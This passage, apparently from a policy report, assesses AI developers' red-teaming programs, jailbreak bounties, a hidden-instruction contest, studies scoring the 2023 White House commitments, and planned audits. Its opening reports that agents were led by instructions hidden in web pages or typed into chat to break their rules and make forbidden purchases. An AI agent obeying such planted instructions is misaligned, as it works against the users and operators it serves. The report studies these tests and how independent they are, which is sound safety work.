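About 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded, and the success rate per user session was 12.7 percent. The session rate was 27.1 percent for attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, and 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly into the chat. Every model broke its rules repeatedly in every type of scenario.

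These rates can't be compared with the results of the biology bounties. The contest had different tasks and many more of them, and a single forbidden purchase was enough to count as a success. It provides little evidence about whether any of these models would help someone make a weapon.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the contest alongside UK AISI, and all three had models in it. But the organizers wrote the scenarios and hid the models' identities from participants. Automated systems judged the attacks first, and participants who disagreed could appeal to human experts from AISI. UK AISI and its US counterpart coordinated the judging. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published bounty terms offer anything similar.

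Influence from sponsors' money is a more realistic worry for the next contest than for this one. Anthropic was a sponsor, and its Claude models came out as the most robust. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also sponsors, their models did worse, and the organizers published success rates for all of them. A sponsor unhappy with its results could withdraw its money or keep its unreleased models out of the next contest, and organizers who know this may hesitate to write the hardest scenarios.

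The prize money was also small, averaging about $86 per participant or less than $3 per successful attack. Organizers split it among several leaderboards, which rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first to break a model. These criteria encourage many quick attacks more than a slow search for one very serious flaw.

Contests of this kind have since become routine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a Gray Swan competition on hidden instructions that ran in late 2025 and at least five times in 2026. UK AISI, a US government center and several major developers were partners. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a new three-week public bounty that includes its own model, Beam. It calls the bounty the largest and most realistic challenge of its type so far, but as a sponsor it has an interest in saying so.

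Third parties can also test for harms that jailbreak bounties leave out. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) discusses three public exercises. In one, held in late 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and the US standards agency NIST let people across the country attack three language models online. Another, in Singapore, looked for cultural bias in nine countries and several languages. A developer that wants to keep its promise about societal risks would learn more from an exercise like Singapore's than from another biology bounty.

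A third-party contest could satisfy both White House promises, one for external red teaming and the other for "contests, or prizes". It might even meet the EU's definition, depending on how much of the organizer's income comes from the developers whose models it tests.

### How studies have scored the programs

Wang and colleagues produced the most detailed assessment of the White House commitments. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers each scored every company on every indicator. They initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The team attributes much of the disagreement, which is fairly high for yes-or-no questions, to vague wording in the commitments.

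The scoring criteria didn't count a bug bounty as external red teaming. A company could earn one point for external red teaming and two for bounties: one for running a bounty, contest or prize, and one for including AI systems in an existing bug bounty. This separation followed the text of the commitments and prevented a company from getting credit twice for the same program.

OpenAI came first overall with 83 percent and Anthropic second with 80 percent. OpenAI missed five points but received full marks on the red-teaming and bounty promises. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for red teaming that covered all the listed risks.

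The 16 companies did badly on bounties, averaging 34.4 percent, and eight got nothing. Each company could earn two points, so the average corresponds to 11 points out of 32. If each of the other eight companies got at least one point, three must have received two and five only one. Wang and colleagues found the low scores surprising, since a company that wants reports of flaws has good reason to advertise its bounty.

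An earlier check by Melissa Heikkilä for MIT Technology Review had similar results. According to Wang and colleagues, she asked the seven original signatories in 2024 what they had done, and six replied. She found evidence of red teaming but less evidence of progress on third-party reporting.

OpenAI's full marks are good evidence that it did what the commitments literally required, but they can't show that the testing was independent. Wang and colleagues gave a point when a company had published enough evidence that it had done what an indicator described, and none of the 30 indicators covers who judged the testers' findings or whether the testers could publish them. A network in which testers wrote their own public reports would have scored the same as one in which the developer controlled everything.

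A low score can also mislead, because a company may have tested its models without writing about it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company kept them, and suggest that companies publish a report within about six months. If the White House had specified this evidence in 2023, it might have had to decide whether a developer could judge its own red teaming.

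Other scorers use a stricter standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the testing practices of eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, with the EU code's requirements. Recruiting outsiders isn't enough to meet the EU standard. A developer could therefore do very well in one study and poorly in another with the same network.

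### Audits and embedded evaluators

Newer rules and promises would have outsiders do more of the judging. Illinois is due to require annual independent audits from 2028. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company. A White House accord with leading developers that month also provided for an outside auditor.

An auditor could check a bounty by reading the rejected reports, recounting the hours and confirming that the developer fixed the flaws it said it had fixed. Nobody outside the developer can do this now. An audit wouldn't replace a bounty, because auditors don't normally spend 3,000 hours trying to break a model.

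Embedded evaluators could help most before release, when an early model may behave badly in the company's own systems and bounty participants usually have no access to it. The evaluators' independence will depend on details such as whether the company can remove them and whether they can publish conclusions it dislikes. Evaluators who need the company's permission to speak would have little independence, even if working in its office every day gives them excellent access.

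The Illinois audits are too far off to provide evidence about the models people use today. The accord and Anthropic's June promise of early access for government partners are both voluntary, and Anthropic didn't say who decides which models are advanced enough to qualify. It wrote that the rules should eventually become law and apply equally to all frontier developers, which would take the decision away from the company.

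### The case that the programs are enough

A developer can make a good case that it has done what it promised. The 2023 commitments required bounties and external red teaming with independent experts. Both companies set up bounties, and OpenAI recruited and paid outside experts to red team. If governments had wanted someone else to judge the results, they could have written that into the commitments, as the EU later did in its own rules.

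The US government's definition of red teaming supports this reading. Biden's executive order, as quoted by Ahmad and colleagues, described it as something people often do "in collaboration with developers of AI". Under that definition, a developer's involvement doesn't disqualify a test as red teaming.

There is also a practical argument for developer-run testing. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a developer's own teams know its systems well, and argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. A developer can put a chemist to work on a new model within days and fix what she finds before launch. An outside organization first has to negotiate a contract, learn how the system works and build its tests. If the aim is to make the next model safer, the chemist may well do more good than the outside organization.

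Holding companies to more than they agreed to could also backfire. These promises were voluntary, and if critics accuse companies of breaking promises they kept, the companies may make vaguer ones next time.

### The case that they are not

The pledges were about public trust as well as safety. The White House wrote that red teaming was essential for "ensuring public confidence in AI". When a developer picks the testers, judges their findings and writes the report, the public still has to take its word for the results. The outside testers make the report better informed, but nobody can check whether it includes what they told the developer.

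The argument that these programs meet the literal wording of the pledges is also weaker for bounties than for networks. Governments put bounties in a clause separate from external testing in 2023 and again in 2024, and the EU listed them under monitoring in 2025. The wording of all three texts therefore weighs against counting a jailbreak bounty as external testing, except perhaps a bounty for a single severe threat under the Seoul commitments.

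A developer's greater knowledge does not justify giving it the final decision on disputed bounty reports. Developers sponsored Gray Swan's contest, which used their unreleased models, but government experts decided appeals. A developer could likewise send disputed bounty reports to outside judges without losing any of its technical knowledge.

On balance, OpenAI can reasonably claim to have kept its 2023 promises as written, and Anthropic can reasonably claim the same for its bounties. Neither company could cite these programs as proof of an independent evaluation, but both also work with outside evaluators, so they don't need to. The lack of an independent evaluation matters more for a developer that has only a network or a bounty, because it could earn points for external red teaming or for bounties even if no one outside the company had ever reached a conclusion about its model.
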